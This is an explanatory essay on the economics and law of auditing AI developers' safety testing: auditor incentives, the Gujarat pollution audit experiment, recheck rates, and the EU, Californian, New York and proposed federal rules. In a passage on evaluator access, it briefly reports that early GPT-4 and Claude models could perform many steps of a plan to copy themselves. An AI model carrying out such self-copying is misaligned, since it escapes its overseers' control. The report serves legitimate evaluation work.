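When the developer and the regulator expect the same harm, the charge leads the developer to release only the systems the regulator would want released. When the developer is more optimistic, it also releases systems that the regulator thinks harmful. Suppose a user pays 100 dollars, the regulator expects 150 dollars of harm per user, and the developer expects 60 and ignores its own small share of the harm. The developer releases the system even though it would have to pay for the harm in full. Doubling the charge would stop it. But if the developer expected only 6 dollars of harm, the government would have to multiply the charge by about 17, and no multiple would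 stop a developer that expected no harm.

The government could instead charge for expected harm in advance and adjust the amount to the developer's beliefs, with optimists paying more. That would work if it knew those beliefs, but if it had to ask, developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose requiring developers to test a system by first releasing it to a limited number of users, with the maximum set by the regulator. Having more users makes the test more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but each additional user adds less to that probability than the one before. The regulator then looks at the results and either allows a general release or makes the developer withdraw the system. In the model, this produces the best outcome by the regulator's estimate, even if the regulator doesn't know what any developer believes.

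A limit on test users works even if the regulator doesn't know what each developer believes. Every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator and bears little of the harm, so they all test up to the limit. A tax per user does worse because the same rate applies to developers with different beliefs, so some test on too many people and others on too few. The tax does lead to the right decision about later release, since the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a system it considers harmful.

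The required test works so well partly because the regulator in the model can see and control the only thing that varies about it, the number of users. The model leaves out how hard the developer looks for problems. A real developer could choose test users who were unlikely to attempt anything dangerous, or barely read their complaints, and still report the permitted number.

The developers in the model also want a bigger test than the regulator allows, because test users are paying customers. In the running example, by contrast, Birch and Cedar want to spend less on the exercise than the regulator would like, and an upper limit doesn't change that. The March 2025 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* used "beta testing" to cover both red-teaming and limited releases. The 2026 version confines the analysis to limited releases, which fit the model better. The result is therefore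 a good argument for releasing risky systems gradually, but not evidence that a red-teaming mandate would get real effort.

Developers sometimes choose a gradual release without being required to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which was intended partly to learn about the risks. In their model, a developer that is uncertain enough about harm to itself will choose to release gradually, but it will let in more users than the regulator would.

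The model also doesn't show that rules always beat charges. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could produce the same result if it jumped sharply, taking all of a developer's revenue when the developer departed from the best choice. They also expect liability to work well where developers know much more about the risks than officials do and the two sides mostly agree. Their argument for testing and approval is strongest where beliefs differ widely or developers couldn't pay for the harm.

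A fine for thin work avoids much of the problem of developers underestimating the danger. Cedar may be certain that its model will never hurt anyone, but its expected fine depends on the chance of an audit and the auditors' skill, not on the chance of an accident. Cedar could also underestimate the audits, but the regulator can correct this by publishing how many it has carried out and how many thin exercises they caught. The regulator may have no record of severe AI accidents to change Cedar's mind about the danger.

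## What makes the auditor do the work?

The fines in the running example deter thin exercises only if auditors recognise 60 percent of them, and recognising them takes effort. An auditor can do a superficial job as easily as a red team can. Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor 2 million dollars, while a superficial one that produces a similar report costs 200,000. The auditor saves 1.8 million dollars by choosing the superficial audit, and the regulator again faces a hidden-action problem, this time with the auditor.

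The regulator could recheck some audits. If it rechecks one in five and recognises 90 percent of the superficial ones, it catches a lazy auditor 18 percent of the time, so the auditor must stand to lose at least 10 million dollars. But a developer that has run a thin exercise and then faces an audit has an expected fine of 36 million dollars (60 percent of 60 million), and would gain by paying the auditor almost that much for a lenient report. To outweigh that payment as well, the auditor's possible loss would have to be about 210 million dollars, which is probably more than many auditing firms are worth. It may be easier to stop developers from rewarding lenient auditors than to deter the auditors with penalties.

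The reward doesn't have to be a bribe. If developers choose their own auditors, the prospect of next year's contract may be enough.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

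Since 1996, a court order had required the plants most likely to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports and close a plant that didn't submit a report.

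But the plants chose and paid the auditors. A full audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants under the ordinary system reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the industry said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, auditors can't always have taken the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them.

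To measure the plants' actual pollution, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to test for the same pollutants at the same places without warning. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors under the ordinary system reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, including 73 percent at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

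### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. About half, chosen by lottery, came under new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
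- The colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell from 29 percent of readings to around 5 percent. Auditors still weren't completely honest: they placed 39 percent of the particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found 14 percent. Hiring better auditors doesn't explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules.

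Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because they released less into the water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which drops to 0.11 if the top 1 percent of readings are capped.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10 percent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70 percent of the time when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Honest audits raised the detection rate for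 every plant, but a plant slightly over the limit still had little to fear. If an AI regulator punished only extreme neglect, better auditors would likewise do little to improve mediocre red-teaming.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked?

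The experiment can't show which part of the new rules made auditors do the work, because every plant under those rules got all the parts together. There were too few plants to test each part on its own, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts would have worked alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or share it with the plant. With rechecks but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor would still be tempted to invent the readings.

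The bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump in the comparison group. That suggests the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers didn't assign its timing at random, so something else that changed that month could have caused the jump.

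The rechecks also raise the question of what keeps the recheckers honest. In Gujarat, the colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they had no clients among the plants to please. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### Should auditors earn more when they find something?

A regulator might try to motivate auditors by paying them for each unsafe developer they catch. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that such bounties can lead to worse audits of AI.

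In their model, each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe developer with probability 0.6, and a perfunctory one never does. Developers that skip safety work get to market sooner unless an auditor catches them and slows them down. The crucial assumption is that developers can see whether their auditor is thorough before they decide how safe to be. They may always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only if the auditor is thorough.

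Bova and colleagues compare bounties with "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it finds the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. If we read the model's units as millions of dollars, being thorough costs an auditor an extra $1 million, and the government pays $1.2 million. The auditor's profits are as follows.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, perfunctory auditor | Vigilant pay, thorough auditor | Vigilant pay, perfunctory auditor |
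|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes developers that audits can deter. Under a bounty, a thorough auditor deters them from cutting corners, so it finds nothing and loses its whole investment. A larger bounty doesn't help, since the auditor never collects it. Auditors therefore stop investing, and developers go back to cutting corners. With vigilant pay, the thorough auditor keeps its 1.2 million because nothing went wrong, while the perfunctory one has to return the money.

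Hiding the auditor's quality from developers wouldn't fix the bounty, because developers would respond to the average quality of auditors instead. Whenever that average was high enough to deter them, auditors would again have nothing to catch. The inspectors in the inspection game, who earned a reward for each crime they uncovered, had the same problem. Bounties also give auditors a reason to exaggerate what they find. Bova and colleagues point out that a rating system can have the same effect if auditors win trust, and future contracts, mainly by exposing developers. The bonus in Gujarat avoided this because auditors could earn it by reporting accurately on any plant, clean or dirty.

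Vigilant pay has a weakness, shown in the first row of the table: if developers become safe whatever the auditor does, a perfunctory auditor earns 1 million more than a thorough one. Auditors then grow complacent, and developers can start neglecting safety again. This is one reason some auditors remain perfunctory in the paper's simulations, where auditors and developers copy their more successful peers.

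The scheme also needs someone to discover what the auditor missed, and the calculations above assume that the government always does. If it discovered only a quarter of the misses, a perfunctory auditor would usually keep its pay, and the payment would have to exceed 4 million dollars before thorough work paid better. A fine for missed problems could create the same incentive with smaller payments, but it might deter good auditors, who in this model still miss 40 percent of unsafe developers. Vigilant pay therefore doesn't remove the need for a regulator with its own experts, as Bova and colleagues accept.

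### Should the regulator decide in advance how much to check?

Financial auditors in the United States mostly reviewed one another until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up an independent board to inspect the audits of public companies. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models the choice between these two systems as one between expertise and commitment. A fellow auditor may sense that something is wrong with an audit, but decides whether to investigate only after the audit. An inspector has no such hunch, but can commit to an amount of checking before the audit begins.

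In the model, a company's project is good or bad with equal probability, and the auditor's effort, β, is its chance of recognising a bad one. If the auditor approves the project, a reviewer checks with probability a. The auditor loses L if the check reveals a bad project. Its best choice of effort is

β = a × L / (2k)

where k measures how quickly effort becomes costly. More checking leads to more effort, but only if the auditor expects the checking to happen.

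A reviewer who waits until after the audit to decide whether to check it will tend to check too little. Most approved projects are good, so each check looks like a waste of money, and the auditor knows the reviewer will think so. The table applies the model's equations to one set of illustrative values (L/k = 0.8, and an investment worth half the reviewer's cost parameter).

| How the reviewer decides | Chance of a check on a bad project the auditor approved | Auditor's chance of recognising a bad project | Bad projects that both miss |
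|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards, with no information | 24% | 10% | 69% |
| In advance, with no information | 32% | 13% | 60% |
| Afterwards, knowing the truth | 50% | 20% | 40% |

Gao and colleagues prove that judgement is better than commitment when the reviewer's information is good and worse when it is poor. In their example, investors would do as well with judgement as with commitment, after counting the cost of checks, if the reviewer learned the truth in about 6 percent of cases and otherwise knew nothing. For judgement to miss no more bad projects than commitment does, the reviewer would need to learn the truth in about 31 percent of cases.

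Fixing the number of rechecks in advance becomes more attractive when rechecks are expensive, because a reviewer who decides after the audit is then even more reluctant to pay for them. This favours advance commitment for AI, where repeating part of an audit could take experts weeks. The model compares pure versions of the two systems, but Gao and colleagues recognise that real systems mix them. An AI regulator could promise to recheck at least one audit in five, chosen at random, and investigate others when a whistleblower or a strange result gave it reason to.

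### What does a developer learn when no audit comes?

A regulator may announce an audit rate and then fail to reach it because it can't hire enough auditors. The Chilean fish vendors seem to have learned from the inspections they experienced, and developers will likewise notice when audits don't happen.

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out many audits. A constrained inspector audits at a low, fixed rate. A functioning one can try harder, but even then an audit may not happen. Every period without an audit makes the firm more confident that its inspector is constrained.

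In the paper's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits 2 percent of the time and a functioning one up to 80 percent, and the firm initially considers the two equally likely. A violation earns the firm 1 unit, detection costs it 4, and an audit detects 90 percent of violations. If the firm ignores the future, it complies when it thinks the chance of an audit is above 22 percent. If it also assumes that a functioning inspector always audits at the 80 percent rate, it initially puts the chance of an audit at 41 percent. That estimate falls to 15 percent after one missed audit and to 5 percent after two.

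Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. A functioning inspector may be doing all it can, but the firm still violates the rules because it doubts that the inspector can act. If one completed audit follows a single missed audit and finds nothing wrong, the firm's estimate of the chance that the inspector can act rises from 15 to 71 percent.

The example probably exaggerates how fast deterrence collapses. The firm may expect little effort even from a functioning inspector, and would then learn less from a missed audit. It may also comply to protect future profits, since detection ends its business with the inspector. In the paper's example, 61 to 9,892 consecutive missed audits are enough to guarantee the trap in every equilibrium, depending on how patient the players are. Lukyanov stresses that these figures are upper limits on the number needed, not predictions.

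Suppose the constrained audit rate rose from 2 to 10 percent and the maximum fell from 80 to 72. The firm would still expect a 41 percent chance of an audit at the start, but after one missed audit it would expect 25 percent instead of 15, and would still comply. The model therefore suggests that, for an AI regulator, a modest number of audits that survives budget cuts and staff departures may be worth more than an ambitious programme that might collapse.

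Random selection by itself produces long gaps between audits. If the regulator audits one exercise in four, a developer has a 32 percent chance of no audit in four consecutive exercises. The developer will draw the wrong conclusion if it can't distinguish a chance gap from an agency that has stopped working. A public record of every completed audit, including those that found nothing, would help it tell the two apart. A list of fines wouldn't, because a successful programme may issue very few.

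### Who is able to audit AI developers?

Eighteen audit firms worked under Gujarat's new rules in the first year. Few organisations could audit the most advanced AI. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the journal version of the vigilant-incentives paper, draws on a British government review that distinguishes between checks of a company's procedures, tests of its systems' effects on users, and studies of how those systems fail. Current rules mostly call for checks of procedures, although only the other two kinds provide direct evidence about the systems. Studying how the latest systems fail is expensive, and Bova et al. expect it to require people who have worked at the scale of companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

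Many suitable auditors will have worked for a developer or hope to. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same auditors became more honest once their incentives changed. But they were measuring pollutants by a standard method, and an auditor deciding whether a red team gave up on a lead too early has much more room for unconscious bias.

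The shortage affects each part of the Gujarat reform differently. Central payment is the easiest to copy, because a government can charge every developer a levy and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment achieves less with three qualified auditors than with eighteen. The same few firms would audit each developer repeatedly, and an auditor might go easy on a company it expected to need later. New auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need a lot of time to get started, as in financial auditing, assignments might last longer than a year.

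Having few developers is also a problem. In simulations by Bova et al., vigilant pay brought less benefit with about 10 AI companies than with 50, while cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference. The number of leading developers is closer to 10 than to 50.

Rechecks are harder for AI than for chimney smoke because nobody knows the right answer, so a second auditor who disagrees with the first may be the one who is wrong. A regulator could avoid this problem by testing auditors on cases where it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could have specialists plant ten flaws in a test copy of a model, or remove part of a red team's log, and count how many of these changes the auditor notices.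 This would measure the detection rate directly, but only for the kinds of flaws that someone thought to plant.

### Who decides what the auditor may examine?

A central fund doesn't make an auditor independent if the developer still controls access. METR, a non-profit research organisation, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. According to Bova et al., it found that they couldn't fully carry out a plan to copy themselves but could do many of the steps. Such tests are possible only if the developer provides the model. Where access is voluntary, an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may not get the next model, even if a central fund pays for its work. This gives the developer much the same power over the evaluator as Gujarat's plants had over their auditors.

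Letting developers control the scope of an audit can weaken it just as much. In the earlier example with ten subjects, a fine of 8 million dollars per subject led all three developers to cover all ten in earnest, because any two of them might be audited. If Birch and Cedar could declare four subjects off limits, they would still prepare the other six but would neglect those four, and even a hardworking, honest auditor could miss the problem.

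Some critics of AI developers say outside evaluators should refuse any assignment whose scope the developer has set, unless the restrictions are public. They also want developers to have no veto over what evaluators publish. Publishing the restrictions takes little effort and lets readers see what a favourable report leaves out. Refusing an assignment is riskier while access is voluntary, because the developer may go without an outside evaluation.

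Developers have good reasons to want some limits on audits. A copy of the model on an auditor's computers is another copy for thieves to steal. An auditor may work for a competitor next year, and logs can contain customers' private conversations. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals if it came out before the developer fixed the flaw. Audits also take time from the engineers who know the system best, who might otherwise be red-teaming it.

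These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. The danger of theft justifies making auditors work on the developer's premises and equipment, but not keeping them from testing a particular subject. Privacy justifies removing names from logs before auditors read them. The risk of helping criminals justifies delaying or cutting technical details in the public report, but the regulator can still read the full version, and the developer doesn't need the power to change the conclusion. A developer might reasonably object to an auditor who recently worked for a rival, and the regulator could then draw another name. If the developer could reject auditors without giving a reason, it would soon be choosing its own auditor.

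## What do AI laws require and penalise, and how have developers responded?

Most AI safety laws in force in December 2026 require developers to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it and report serious incidents. Few require anyone outside the company to judge how well it does these things.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice describes how developers of the most powerful ones can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) compares the Code with California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks from models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add outside audits. The last row of the table describes its July text.

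| Law | Activity required | Who checks | Random audit? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (fines possible since August 2026) | Assess and reduce severe risks; test models; report incidents; under the Code, use outside evaluators for most new models | European Commission, through its AI Office | No; the Commission chooses what to examine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
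| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | State attorney general | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | As in California, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports | State attorney general | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Publish a framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year; for the largest developers, an outside assessment at least every six months | Auditors hired by the developer; Commerce Department; federal and some state attorneys general | No, but the department could order extra assessments at any time | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

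Legislators disagree about whether to require outside evaluation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required it, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026, makes outside evaluation compulsory.

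CSIS also finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. These laws add little work for a careful developer, which has already done most of what they require. They may still matter for a developer that had no safety plan, but they are unlikely to make one whose safety work is superficial put in real effort.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police", and it carries no legal penalty.

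### Are the fines large enough?

In the running example, a thin exercise saves 9 million dollars and carries a 15 percent chance of a fine, so the fine has to reach 60 million dollars to cancel out the saving on average.

The EU caps fines at 3 percent of turnover, which is $60 million for a developer with a turnover of $2 billion. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, so even a 1.5 percent chance of the full fine would offset the saving. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million. That is roughly the fine needed in the running example if the regulator audits every exercise, but far too little if it audits one in four.

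These are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and it may fine a developer much less than 600 million for a badly run test that hurt nobody. Developers will know more about the expected penalty once the Commission has fined someone.

California's cap is much too low to remove the developer's gain in the running example. Even if the attorney general caught every thin exercise, a single fine of 1 million dollars would leave the developer 8 million better off. To remove the gain, the state would have to prove nine violations in every thin exercise if detection were certain, or 60 at the example's odds of detection. New York has a higher cap for repeat violations, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's office, so four violations would be enough there if detection were certain, or 21 at the example's odds.

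It isn't clear how many violations a court would find in one superficial exercise. If a developer had promised ten separate tests and neglected them all, the attorney general might argue for ten violations. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", the court might find one violation or none.

The same uncertainty matters more under the FRONTIER Act, because each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. Suppose a developer releases a model without the thorough testing its framework promised. The developer could argue that the violation ended with the release, while the government could argue that it continued for as long as the model was on sale. If the model stayed on sale for a year, the maximum penalty would be $1 million on the developer's reading and $365 million on the government's.

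Losing access to a market can cost more than a fine. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If a developer earned 20 billion dollars a year, a quarter of it from the EU, a complete suspension there would cost it almost 14 million dollars in revenue a day. After five days, the lost revenue would exceed the 60-million-dollar fine, though the lost profit would be smaller because the developer would also save some running costs. This threat works better against a company with large sales than against a start-up that hasn't released anything.

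### What exactly can a developer be fined for?

The penalty section of SB 53, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists four failures by large developers: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following their own framework. The first three concern documents and reports, but the fourth can affect the quality of the safety work, because a developer that promises a particular test in its framework has to carry it out.

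But each developer writes its own promises. Suppose Alder's framework promises six months of attacks by outside experts, while Cedar's promises "testing proportionate to the risk". If both run only the two-week exercise, Alder has clearly broken its framework, but Cedar can argue that it hasn't. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make their promises vaguer. In Khan and Wright's terms, a developer largely decides for itself what counts as adequate effort.

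There are limits to how vague the framework can be. It has to cover set topics, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and secures its models. Customers and journalists can also read it, so a framework with no real commitments would be embarrassing, at least for a developer whose customers care about safety.

Californian officials also have no regular way to find out what happened inside the company. Only the attorney general can enforce the law (McGuireWoods, 2025), and without compulsory audits the office will depend on published documents, incident reports and employees. Employees may be the best source, since a red-teamer knows whether her team followed up its leads or stopped after two weeks.

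SB 53 protects some of these employees. According to Kodama and Chen, staff responsible for assessing or managing risk can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general without retaliation, and other employees in California are protected when they report that their employer broke the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If there were a 15 percent chance that someone would report a thin exercise and the state would prove its case, the law would match the running example's odds of detection without an audit. However, an employee who reports thin testing must reasonably believe that it created such a danger or broke the law, and a vague framework makes it harder to show that the law was broken.

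The EU's Code comes closer to regulating effort. Under it, evaluators should have adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, including versions with few safeguards where security allows. It recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. The thin exercise in the running example lasts two weeks, or ten business days, so an official could ask why the developer allowed only half the recommended time. The developer might be able to justify this, since the Code doesn't make 20 days an absolute minimum. Access also doesn't guarantee effort, because a team can have 20 days and use only five.

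The Code also requires outside evaluators for each new model unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, time and resources. This is better than only requiring developers to hire evaluators, because an outside team with no access can do little more than confirm what the developer says.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in this position may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Developers therefore have a mild version of Fryer's menu, a choice between an agreed set of practices and closer questioning. But refusing to sign is weak evidence that a developer is careless, because the company may object to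 the Code's wording or expect its lawyers to get better terms.

### Who would do the auditing under the FRONTIER Act?

The federal bill distinguishes developers by size. A "large" developer has had over 50 million dollars in revenue and spent at least 1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A "very large" developer, with over 5 billion in revenue and at least 10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and the safety work were adequate. The assessor would report at least every six months.

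A developer could pass the yearly audit by making modest promises and keeping them. The six-monthly assessment is meant to prevent this, so it comes closer to an audit of effort than any other requirement in the table. But under the bill, protection is adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the assessment could therefore reveal more about the model than about the developer's effort.

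Like the Gujarat factories, the developers would choose and pay their own auditors. The bill bars developers and auditors from having a financial stake in each other, and bars developers from tying payment for the yearly audit to its result. Auditors could still want to please a developer in the hope of being hired again the next year. The assessor would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate over the conclusions first.

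The department would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This resembles the vigilant incentives of Bova and colleagues. Officials could also order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings. Unlike the rechecks in Gujarat, these wouldn't have to be random or follow a rate announced in advance.

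Victims of a disaster could rarely sue a licensed assessor, because they would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the assessor caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. There is a case for this immunity, since liability for a single catastrophe would bankrupt almost any audit firm, and few would take the work at that risk. But it makes the threat of losing the licence, and the department's readiness to carry out that threat, much more important.

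The rules on access are mostly sensible. The developer could make the yearly auditors work on its premises and restrict copying, which protects the model from theft. It could also restrict their note-taking, which would make it harder to check later how thorough the audit was. For the six-monthly assessments, security rules would have to be narrowly tailored, and the report would have to describe any serious limit on what the assessor could examine.

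The bill is weakest in how it handles a bad assessment. The developer would have 14 days to describe the corrections it had made or planned, and the assessor would then have a week to say whether they were adequate. The July text sets fines for not hiring an assessor, withholding access, missing a report or misrepresenting the facts, but not for receiving a poor assessment. A developer that did superficial safety work would be criticised in a partly redacted public report and asked to improve, provided its framework didn't require the missing work and the danger wasn't imminent.

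The department could close some of this gap by regulation, since the bill lets it set minimum requirements for frameworks and fines developers that don't comply with their own frameworks. For example, it could require every framework to commit the developer to making an assessor's corrections.

The bill is much tougher when the danger is imminent. The assessor would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model or its use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. The penalty for defying an order would be up to 10 million dollars a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. These powers would let officials stop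 a model they already believed was dangerous, but would do little to make a developer look for undiscovered dangers.

The bill may change before anyone votes on it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to a House committee on 23 July. In November, Democrats won both chambers, and Trahan, the Democratic co-author, began revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The new version would add audits for developers whose AI systems help build new models.

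The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits. Under an outline that Trahan released on 19 November, more protective state laws would instead remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would let Illinois keep a stricter audit rule than the federal one.

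### Early enforcement in Europe

In late August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under its new powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to over 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks. The other covered model safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to some of the most advanced developers.

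The missing summaries were easy to find because anyone can see whether a company has published one. The safety questions come closer to measuring effort, but the developer supplies the answers. Fines for incorrect or misleading answers give developers a reason to be truthful, and the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the information is insufficient.

The office therefore tends to audit where it already has doubts. This saves money, but a developer whose paperwork looks complete has a good chance of avoiding an evaluation. If the office also ran a small number of evaluations at random, developers that write good reports would still risk being evaluated.

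The evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team for the size of the industry, but only a few companies build the most powerful models. Suppose ten developers each release two models a year, and a thorough evaluation takes six people three months. If the unit spent a quarter of its time on evaluations, it could evaluate six of the 20 models, or 30 percent, which is more than the running example needs. Apart from the staff count, these figures are invented, and an evaluation could take much longer. The unit may also find it harder to hire people who can recognise superficial work than to make time for evaluations.

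### New York City's required bias audit

No AI safety law has been in force long enough for researchers to measure its effect. The closest precedent is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the previous year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

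The bias audit is a required activity, despite its name, because the law has no penalty for poor results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but the law sets no passing score. An employer can publish figures that look bad and keep using the tool, though it may then face a lawsuit under other laws.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13.

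Many of the other employers may have obeyed the law. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have concluded that a manager's involvement exempted it, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". An employer with an unflattering audit also has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

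*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received only two in two years. A rejected candidate seldom knows that software was involved, let alone that nobody had tested it. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, which misdirected three-quarters of them.

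The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real breaches, the department had recognised only about 6 percent of them, even though the duty mainly involves putting a document on a website. A superficial red-team exercise is much harder to recognise than a breach of that duty.

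Each fine is also small, at most 500 dollars for a first violation and 1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer over half a million dollars, enough to pay for many bias audits. But with two complaints in two years, employers had little reason to expect any fine.

This record doesn't show that required AI audits must fail. Local Law 144 in effect let employers decide whether it covered them, but AI safety laws mostly avoid that problem by using computing power and revenue to define which developers they cover. These laws also cover so few developers that a missing document would stand out. The risk of weak enforcement applies more directly to them, because an official who waits for complaints will rarely hear about a superficial safety exercise.

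### Promises and scorecards

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight such commitments. The average score was only a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent.

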